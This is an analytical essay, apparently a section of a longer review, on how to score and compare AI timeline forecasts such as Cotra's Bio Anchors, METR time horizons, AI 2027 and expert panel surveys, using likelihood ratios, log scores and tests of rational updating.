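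No system measured so far reaches the long-horizon anchor, and METR's current tasks couldn't show it if one did. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a Planned Obsolescence post by Cotra, who now works at METR, reports that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If horizons double every four months, as Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), a 16-hour horizon in March 2026 would grow to 278 hours by the summer of 2027, and METR would need new tasks to measure it.

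Cotra also doubts that time horizons make sense for very long projects. People can't usefully split up an hour of debugging, but they can split up a month's work, and nearly any project that takes years. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the others and keep a project of any size moving. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. To the extent it does work, the 15% she gave to the long-horizon anchor in 2020 was too high.

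### Forecasts that named a milestone and a date

Other forecasters, and Cotra herself in later years, did commit to milestones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Domain experts in the 2022 tournament | Same | 8.6% | Same |
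| Ege Erdil, 2023 | AI wins gold at the Olympiad | Maybe five years away | Under two years |
| Ege Erdil, 2023 | Single AI companies earn about $30 billion a year | Ten years away | Under three years |
| Cotra, about the end of 2023 | AI agents saturate a new set of benchmarks | Two to three years | On track for one to one and a half |
| AI 2027, published in April 2025 | Fifteen numerical predictions for 2025 | The scenario's own pace | 58% to 66% of that pace |
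| Cotra, 14 January 2026 | Longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | At least 16 hours by March |

Only AI 2027 expected too much.

The tournament is the same Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament whose participants underestimated spending on training runs. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

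| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying down each column gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the domain experts. This overstates the evidence because the four questions aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would get all four wrong. If the four results count as a single observation, the ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8. The true ratio is somewhere between the two, and a judge can't say where without knowing how the forecasters thought the questions were linked.

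An earlier contest had a similar result. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his results. Progress on MATH was in the far tail of what experts and superforecasters had predicted. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

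In a 2023 discussion with Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil, a researcher with longer timelines than most people in the field, described a median scenario in which individual AI companies would earn something like $30 billion a year in about ten years. OpenAI earned about $4 billion in 2024. By August 2026, its revenue run rate had passed $40 billion, according to the Business Times (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*), and Anthropic's had passed $65 billion, according to one source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so neither company has necessarily booked that much in twelve months, but the milestone still came about seven years early.

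Around the start of 2025, after the first signs of this, Erdil shortened his median timeline for the automation of all remote work from 40 years to 30. Mathematics and revenue had run ahead of his expectations by a factor of two or three. He didn't shorten his timeline by that much because he cared more about coherence over long tasks and the ability to act independently, where progress still looked to him roughly on trend.

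Cotra predicted some AI capabilities too late and others too early. In late 2023 and early 2024 she funded new benchmarks made of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and expected AI agents to saturate them during 2026. By early 2025 agents were saturating them about twice as fast as she had guessed. But agents could do hour-long coding tasks before a product could book flights and reserve restaurants well enough for her to use it, and she had expected the reverse.

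Her January 2026 forecast is the easiest of these to score because she gave percentiles. The best model then had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 because recent progress looked faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. By early March she had called this forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the true year-end figure would be over 100 hours. She also doubted that METR could build tasks fast enough to measure it. If it can't, the forecast may never resolve, even though it was precise and METR is one of the organisations best placed to check it.

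The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in early 2026. For each numerical prediction, it compared the real pace of progress with the scenario's, with 1 meaning exactly on pace. Averaging within categories and then across them gave 0.58 to 0.66. Averaging the individual predictions gave 0.75, with a median of 0.84, but seven of the fifteen were about compute, and the group didn't want compute to dominate the result. A judge could defend either average, but they give noticeably different dates.

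At 65% of the pace, everything takes about one and a half times as long (1/0.65). AI 2027 forecasts that AI systems will go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Counting from publication in April 2025, the start of that period moves from 21 months away to 32, and the end from 33 months away to 51. This gives the group's own estimate of late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

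This method is simple, and the group published its predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet. But the method assumes that the scenario was right about the distance to superintelligence and wrong only about the speed, and nothing that happened in 2025 tests the distance. A pace of 0.65 is also not a proper score, because the scenario gave one path with no probabilities. The group also graded its own work, and found most of its descriptive predictions on track. One exception was the top American company's lead over its rivals, which the group had put at three to nine months and now puts at zero to two months.

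### How far a milestone should move the curve

A milestone is evidence about the date of TAI only if it was more probable in some futures than in others. Suppose a judge divides the futures into early ones, where TAI arrives between 2027 and 2036, and late ones, where it arrives after that or never. When a milestone M happens, the judge updates the odds:

new odds of early = old odds of early × P(M if early) / P(M if late)

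The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

Bio Anchors gave TAI a 4% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and an 18% chance by the end of 2036. If TAI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, its chance of arriving by the end of 2036 becomes (18 − 4)/(100 − 4), or about 15%.

One possible milestone is AI systems finishing half of eight-hour software tasks by spring 2026. As an invented example, suppose this had a 60% chance in early futures, where TAI arrives by 2036, and a 20% chance in late ones. The likelihood ratio is then 3. If the milestone is met, the weight on early futures rises from 14 points to 42, while late futures stay at 82, so the chance of TAI by 2036 rises to 42/124, or 34%.

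Now suppose the judge also expected the milestone to come with a visible effect on the economy, such as a clear rise in how much finished software companies release. Say that, given the milestone, this effect had a 50% chance of appearing by now in early futures and a 20% chance in late ones. The chance of not seeing it by now was then 50% in early futures and 80% in late ones, a ratio of 0.625. If it hasn't appeared, multiplying 3 by 0.625 gives about 1.9, and the chance of TAI by 2036 is only 24%.

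| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | TAI by 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No TAI by the end of 2026 | | 15% | 2056 |
| Also, AI finishes half of eight-hour tasks | 3 | 34% | 2046 |
| Also, no visible economic effect | 1.9 | 24% | 2050 |
| Eight-hour tasks, but nearly as probable in late futures (60% against 50%) | 1.2 | 17% | 2054 |

The medians are calculated on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape within each group of futures. A more careful judge would give each arrival year its own probability for the milestone, which would avoid the sudden drop after 2036.

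The last row matters most for track records. If the judge thinks a 2020 forecaster who expected TAI in the 2060s would still have expected eight-hour tasks by 2026, the milestone is barely evidence. Every row that includes the benchmark result uses the same result, so the differences between those rows come from the judge's beliefs about early and late futures. For Bio Anchors, nobody wrote those beliefs down in 2020.

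People who have seen the same AI products can therefore draw different conclusions. When useful personal assistants failed to appear in 2024, Cotra took this as some evidence for longer timelines. Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2027, hardly changed his forecast because he had expected popular assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. He thought their absence was about as probable if AGI came early as if it came late, so his likelihood ratio was close to 1. Cotra said that if the assistants had arrived along with the fast benchmark progress, her timelines would have matched his.

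Over a few months, the Redwood Research author raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. His odds went from 0.18 to a bit over 0.4, so he treated everything he had learned as a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. He had expected the gap between easily checked projects and METR's tasks to be a factor of 4, and it turned out to be about 20. He weighed this against AI systems' poor judgment and the foolish mistakes they made when he tried to automate research projects. A ratio of 2.4 is a good deal smaller than the "shorter timelines" of his opening lines might suggest, and he called his own numbers unstable.

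### Whether near-term accuracy carries over

Cotra's benchmark forecasts were too slow, and AI 2027's were too fast. A judge might correct their longer-range dates accordingly, or trust whoever did best on the near-term questions, but either step assumes that accuracy over a year or two is evidence of accuracy over decades.

To test this, the tournament's organisers compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. So far, the correlations are all close to zero, and none is statistically significant. This means the more accurate forecasters don't share a view that a judge could adopt. Short-run skill may still be useful in the long run, since nobody can yet know who is right about 2100.

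The tournament was also a rough measure of skill, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, because the 38 questions also covered weapons and climate technology, and both groups expected too much of climate technology. Individual forecasters did no better than predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was about one standard deviation more accurate, but even that didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

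The best evidence on longer periods comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and various borders to change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts resolved in 2022.

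| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the 25-year horizon | 42 | 40 |
| Share where the event happened | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' Brier score (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons beat the generalists, and also beat a rule based on advance knowledge of how often such events would happen. Specialists on borders had no advantage, and errors on borders grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on nuclear weapons as forecasts reached further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues suggest from these results that accuracy fades more slowly among forecasters who do well early on, which is what someone judging AI timelines would hope to find.

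Tetlock and his coauthors acknowledge that their study is small. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered at a rate of about one country a minute. The scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. The researchers also picked slow-moving subjects with a known history, to give forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI progress since 2020 has been fast and TAI has no history.

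Another question from 1997 is more like the question of when TAI will arrive. Tetlock asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, which hadn't happened since 1945. Proliferation specialists gave lower probabilities than generalists for the first 25 years, and since nobody used one, they scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if there had been a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007, and the specialists did worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. The specialists' better score had depended on no war happening. Forecasters who gave the lowest probabilities to TAI in the 2020s are in the same position.

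The specialists' good record also wouldn't have helped anyone choose between the longer forecasts, because the two groups' forecasts were nearly the same. Specialists put the chance of nuclear war at 29% over the next 50 years and 40% over the next 100, while generalists put it at 30% and 42%.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will allow the first check on whether forecasters who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

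## Using later forecasts as a stand-in for the outcome

Most people who judge Bio Anchors today compare it with what informed people now believe. This is reasonable because forecasters in 2026 know things that nobody knew in 2020. But the verdict depends heavily on which newer forecast the judge picks.

### Averaging the score over a newer belief

Call the older forecast F and the newer belief G. The judge divides the future into blocks of years, with a last block for "later or never". Nobody knows which block TAI will fall in, so nobody knows F's log score, the logarithm of the probability F gave to what happens. But G gives each block a probability, and the judge can use those probabilities as weights to average the scores F might get:

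expected log score of F under G = Σ G(i) × ln F(i)

G(i) and F(i) are the probabilities the two forecasts give to block i. Adding and subtracting Σ G(i) × ln G(i) splits the sum into two parts:

expected log score of F under G = −H(G) − D(G‖F)

The entropy of G, H(G) = −Σ G(i) × ln G(i), measures the uncertainty in G. The divergence of G from F, D(G‖F) = Σ G(i) × ln(G(i)/F(i)), measures how much worse F is expected to score than G.

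The engineer who thinks her bridge has a 30% chance of opening late expects a log score of −0.61 if she says 30%. The 0.61 is the entropy of her belief, her average surprise even if the belief is exactly right. If she says 10%, she expects −0.76, and the extra 0.15 is the divergence between her belief and her forecast.

Entropy depends only on G, so it is the same for every older forecast the judge compares. The ranking therefore depends only on divergence, and the forecast closest to G scores best. If the judge also scores G itself, no other forecast can do better.

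*Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* (2019) uses "rational belief", the belief that follows from all the evidence so far, as the stand-in for the outcome. A judge has to update it whenever new evidence arrives. Once the outcome is known, it has probability 1 under rational belief, whose entropy falls to zero, and the formula becomes the ordinary log score.

### The expert panel and the AI Futures Project

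The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event being forecast was more than half the panel agreeing that such a system exists.

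The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, but they put the panel's overall median at about 2057.

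The panel's five blocks each get 20%. The comparison forecast is the invented one from the scoring example, which has a constant yearly chance and a median of 2030.

| TAI arrives in | Expert panel | Bio Anchors | Steady rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 20% | 20.2% | 39.2% |
| 2040–2050 | 20% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| 2051–2065 | 20% | 10.6% | 8.1% |
| 2066–2100 | 20% | 20.4% | 4.0% |
| Later or never | 20% | 22.0% | 0.4% |

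The columns for the older forecasts add up to less than 100% because Bio Anchors gave 4% to the years up to 2026 and the rival gave those years 34%. These percentages rightly count against the forecasts.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company will develop an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

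A median alone isn't enough to calculate an expected score. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Brendan Halstead gives probabilities for specific dates, with a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Cotra's model makes a similar assumption. The expert panel's question had no such condition, so the panelists should have allowed for regulation and pauses.

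Halstead's figures fall into three blocks: 60% for 2027–2029 (including the last months of 2026), 20% for 2030–2034, and 20% for later or never.

| Expected log score (nearer zero is better) | Under the expert panel | Under Halstead's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | −1.69 | −2.65 |
| Steady rival | −2.83 | −1.82 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | −2.67 | −3.21 |
| Best possible | −1.61 | −0.95 |

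The two columns use different blocks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Bio Anchors beats the steady rival by 1.15 under the panel's belief but loses to it by 0.83 under Halstead's.

The Bio Anchors forecast is almost the same as the panel's. The divergence between them is 0.08, and about half of that comes from the 4% probability Bio Anchors assigned to years that have already passed. A judge who trusts the panel therefore has no grounds for calling Bio Anchors too late.

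The last block, "later or never", accounts for 0.81 of its 1.15 lead over the rival, which gave that block 0.4%. A judge who used the panel's median of 2050 but forgot the condition on it would drop that block, and the lead would shrink to 0.42.

Under Halstead's forecast, the ranking depends on treating an automated coder as if it were TAI. If TAI instead follows the automated coder by a fixed number of years, the rival stays ahead with a lag of up to seven years, and Bio Anchors moves ahead at eight. Halstead thought that if AI also automated chip research, getting from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would be quite unlikely to take more than five years. The economy might need several more years to grow much faster, so an eight-year lag is possible, but it is longer than the AI Futures view suggests.

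### How far apart current forecasts are

Karnofsky's newer view, which puts the probability of TAI at more than 50% by 2036 and even by about 2031, is useful because he was forecasting the same event as Cotra. A judge can compare Bio Anchors with the rival by considering only whether TAI arrives by a chosen date. For the end of 2031, anyone who gives TAI a probability above about 36% should prefer the rival, so Karnofsky's view counts against Bio Anchors. For 2036 the threshold is about 52%, and "more than 50%" could fall on either side of it. This comparison ignores how each forecast spreads its probability after the chosen date, which is where the rival is weakest.

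| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, December 2025 | TAI | None stated | More than 50% by 2036, and even by about 2031 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Arrives before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | Same | Median 2047 |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Fully automated AI research and development | Current trends continue for two more years | Plausible in 2028 |
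| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | As fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |

The last row is from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A company has a superhuman AI researcher roughly when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The group changed its forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though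 they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

If TAI itself arrived in 2027, the steady rival would beat Bio Anchors by a wide margin, because it gave that year 4.4% and Bio Anchors gave it 1%. But a superhuman AI researcher is not yet TAI, and other people read the evidence from that autumn differently. *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and expressed concern that some people were overreacting. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

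Opinion also shifts quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls explaining in January why experts' timelines had grown longer, just as opinion was turning toward shorter ones. By July his own had shortened by about a year, which he thought typical of people who follow the subject closely, though he still saw a very real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. On Metaculus, the median for "weakly general AI", which falls far short of TAI, moved later between 2025 and 2026. A judge who scored Bio Anchors in October 2025 and again in November 2026 could have reached opposite verdicts without learning anything new about the report.

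Recent accuracy gives some reason to prefer the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. The expert panel also seems to have underestimated progress. Its median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR reported one of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

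This is evidence about the next year or two, and the 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and views about 2100. It might justify giving less weight to the panel's forecasts for the 2020s, but it has little bearing on the 20% probability the panel gave to a date after 2100 or never, which accounts for most of Bio Anchors' lead.

### What changed Cotra's mind in 2022

Cotra's own later forecast is another possible stand-in for the outcome. In August 2022 she raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from about 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She also gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her odds of TAI by 2036 rose from 0.15/0.85 to 0.35/0.65, a factor of three. She read this as the likelihood ratio for everything she had seen and worked out since 2020.

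The first reason she gave was that she had lowered the bar. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work in machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up AI research and soon produce a model that could do science. In her example, a scientist-AI that would take humans ten more years to develop would take only one if AI systems made the field ten times faster.

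The lower bar also led Cotra to expect shorter training horizons. She had assumed that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, which would require training on long tasks. She still hadn't seen evidence that this could be done with little computation, but she no longer thought the first transformative models needed it. Programming suits short training horizons because there is a lot of code to learn from, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code. She also gave significant weight to simply scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain. Her old short-horizon anchor had assumed a typical horizon of 32 seconds, compared with about one second for a language model.

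Her other reasons concerned the inputs. She had extended past trends in chips and algorithms without considering how more investment, or AI systems doing some of the research, would affect them. Her starting price for compute had also been almost ten times too high.

Cotra treated what had happened in AI since 2020 as a smaller part of the case. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already assumed this in her model, so it raised her confidence only modestly. Progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted, though she was unsure how much that should change her view. On the other side, companies had found fewer uses for language models than she expected, and new research suggested that training a model of a given size took more data than she had thought.

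Much of the change therefore came from thinking harder about the question. She gave more weight to language-model-like training, which she said she had already thought of in 2020 but had found less salient then, so she might have been able to make the revision two years earlier.

### Testing whether revisions are rational

If Cotra had been able to predict in 2020 that she would later raise her probability, she should have raised it then. A rational forecaster's expected future probability equals her current one. Her probability will change as she learns things, but nobody should be able to predict the average change using only what she already knows.

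Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test that an outsider can run without knowing what the forecaster learned. Let p be her probability at one time and q her probability at the next. They define two quantities:

- movement = (q − p)², added up over all her revisions
- uncertainty = p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%

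For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision,

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

In one of their examples, someone watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. She starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she goes to 50%, and the second toss takes her to 0% or 100%, so her total movement is 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

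Cotra's revision from 15% to 35% is a movement of 0.2², or 0.04. Her uncertainty rose from 0.1275 to 0.2275, so the reduction was −0.10. Movement minus reduction is 0.14, but for a rational forecaster it would average zero.

The theorem concerns averages, though, so a single revision can be large. Among rational forecasters who start at 15%, up to 43% (0.15/0.35) could later reach 35% or more, provided the rest fell far enough to keep the average at 15%. Karnofsky's rise from at least 10% to more than 50% is more surprising. If he started at exactly 10%, his chance of reaching 50% was at most one in five, and a higher starting figure would make the rise less surprising.

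A rise in uncertainty isn't a sign of a mistake either. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty about the automated coder should fall on average over the next year, "but also it could easily go up".

Augenblick and Rabin's formula implies that a rational forecaster starting at 15% has at most a 5% chance of accumulating more than 1.95 of movement before the question resolves. Cotra's movement is 0.04, so she would need to make nearly 50 revisions of that size, up and down, before anyone could reject the idea that she was rational on this evidence alone. Too little movement can't show that a single forecaster is irrational.

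A series of forecasts that always moves in the same direction looks more suspicious, but a rational forecaster could make many small cuts and one large increase. If an event hasn't happened yet, the probability that it will happen by a fixed deadline should drift down in quiet years and occasionally jump on big news. For example, six quiet years would lower Bio Anchors' 18% probability for 2036 to about 15%.

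The test works on probabilities, which have a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Most public discussion follows median dates instead, and Augenblick and Rabin show that expected values can't be tested this way without knowing how spread out the forecast was. A ten-year move is large for someone who was sure of the date to within three years, and small for someone whose range covered a century. The same problem affects the institute's expert panel, whose members also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Over nine months, the average rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, but those averages alone can't show whether the panel changed its mind too slowly.

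To test for bias, a judge needs many series about different questions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes how to calculate the excess of movement over uncertainty reduction for each series and check whether the average differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this version only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take 75 revisions the size of Cotra's. They applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% too much movement on average. Forecasters whose predictions moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so a judge could learn something about Cotra's habits from her forecasts on other questions.

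Pooling AI timelines from different groups wouldn't supply the missing series. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years. They were all reacting to the same progress in language models, so their revisions are closer to one independent observation than to five.

Cotra gave a better reason for suspicion in the update itself. She thought she had an incentive to revise too little, because a large change would make her earlier view look less reasonable. If she was right, her next revision was predictably upward, and she should have made it at once. She also saw pressure in the other direction, because most of her social circle believed in short timelines and she had heard plenty of criticism that hers were too long and very little that they were too short.

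*Quickly, There's No Time* makes a similar complaint about November 2026, when many people shortened their timelines after METR reported on the pace of work at Anthropic, although Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing that pace for months. If the METR report was predictable from what the companies had already said, a rational forecaster would have made most of that revision before it came out.

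### Later forecasters had read Cotra

A later forecast would be a better stand-in for the outcome if it were independent of the report it is used to judge. Kokotajlo has recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. When someone suggested that his intuition had come first and the parameters afterwards, he replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

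Epoch AI's Direct Approach has a similar structure to Bio Anchors, but estimates the compute needed for TAI from scaling laws instead of from brains. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its performance. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the Direct Approach's default settings give a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050, though Epoch AI doesn't present these as its staff's overall view. The AI Futures Project's model also sets a requirement in effective compute and works out when AI development will reach it. It bases the requirement on time horizons, revenue or the speed-up that AI gives programmers.

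Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that if he had to give timelines, the work descended from Bio Anchors and METR's time horizons would influence him most. He called compute-based forecasting the worst method "except all those other approaches that have been tried". He also thought the original dates were too late, mainly because the model left out how AI would speed up AI research before transformative AI.

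Despite this shared ancestry, the medians from Kokotajlo, the Direct Approach and the AI Futures Project are all earlier than Cotra's 2052, so copying can't explain why they disagree with her about the date. But a judge shouldn't count them as three independent pieces of evidence against her forecast, because all three come from putting newer numbers into the same kind of calculation. Their agreement also can't show that compute is the right thing to measure. If TAI turns out to depend mostly on something else, Cotra and her successors will all be wrong, and a judge couldn't detect the error from the small differences between their forecasts.

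The expert panel avoids some of this problem because its members can use any method they like, though nobody has published how many of them had read Cotra or her successors. But its forecasts are circular in another way, because its question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists. Members therefore had to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, and if the panel were slow to recognise AGI, the question would resolve later, making its late forecasts correct.

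## Testing claims that a forecast was vindicated or refuted

Most people who argued about Bio Anchors in the winter of 2025–26 called it right, wrong, or right for the wrong reasons without calculating a score. They were often arguing about different things, because some were judging Cotra's method, some her date, and some the foundation that employed her.

### The verdicts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and has written about AI timelines since the 1990s, started the argument in December 2025. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had reached bad timelines by invalid reasoning and that these beliefs controlled its grants. His main example was Cotra's median of about 30 years. He asked readers to correct him if he was wrong.

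A little later, Scott Alexander judged on Astral Codex Ten that most of Cotra's premises had held but that her date was about twenty years too late, mainly because of the algorithmic input. He put current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and thought that people with later dates mostly expected today's methods to fail, the opposite of what Cotra assumed. That range is too narrow, since the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had a median of 2050 in spring 2026, even assuming AGI arrives this century.

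One reply to Alexander rejected the split. Its author argued that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, that Cotra's was wrong and Yudkowsky's was right, and that good premises don't make up for a bad date.

Rohin Shah, who had called compute-based forecasting the worst method except for all the others, kept defending it in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He conceded that its central step was "kind of a crazy argument", which was to assume that the efficiency gap between natural and man-made things is about the same in every field, so that comparing cameras with eyes helps us compare computers with brains. An eight-page document supported this assumption. Shah said he would trust it more if someone settled which quantities to compare, added more examples, and checked whether the gap had been consistent across fields in 1950 or 2000. He still thought the calculation should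 influence people's opinions more than a gut feeling about how close AI is.

Another commenter thought that a weak argument should barely change anyone's beliefs. Whatever year AI arrives, people will have made poor arguments for many other years, so a poor argument for 2050 is almost as likely to appear if AI comes in 2030 as if it comes in 2050, which puts its likelihood ratio close to 1. Shah agreed with this reasoning but did not consider the compute framework a weak argument. He gave it a "medium" probability of being a good way to think about the subject, though he expected many of its details to change.

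### Yudkowsky's argument in 2021

Yudkowsky had attacked the method four years earlier. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imaginary conversation between him and a series of forecasters. The first is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive.

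Yudkowsky thought the date depended on three things:

- how much computing power people can buy, which anyone can plot on a graph
- how much researchers know about building minds, which is much harder to measure
- how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge, about which nobody knows almost anything

Not knowing any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast, however carefully the forecaster works on the other two. He thought biology couldn't supply the third because computers and brains use computation so differently. By analogy, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. We can see that this inference is silly because we know how brains and chips use energy. We don't know how brains or future AI systems use computation, so he argued that we can't use one to forecast the other.

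Alexander made a similar point in 2022 with a parody on Astral Codex Ten. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will have spaceships when they can build ships as big as the Moon. The longest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long and ship lengths were doubling every 18 years, so he predicts spaceships in 2052.

One reply is that Cotra included the computation needed for training, which Moravec left out. Yudkowsky answered that each new forecaster believes they have corrected the last one's mistake. He also applied her assumption to the past. If algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, they became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using 2006 methods should then be able to match any 2021 result with 50 times as much computing power. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 were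 only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

Evidence from chess partly supports him. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern algorithms would have let a team win in 1995 with about one-fiftieth of the computation, and modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over 1,000. But Christiano also found that extra computation could hardly bring the old algorithms up to the standard of 2015.

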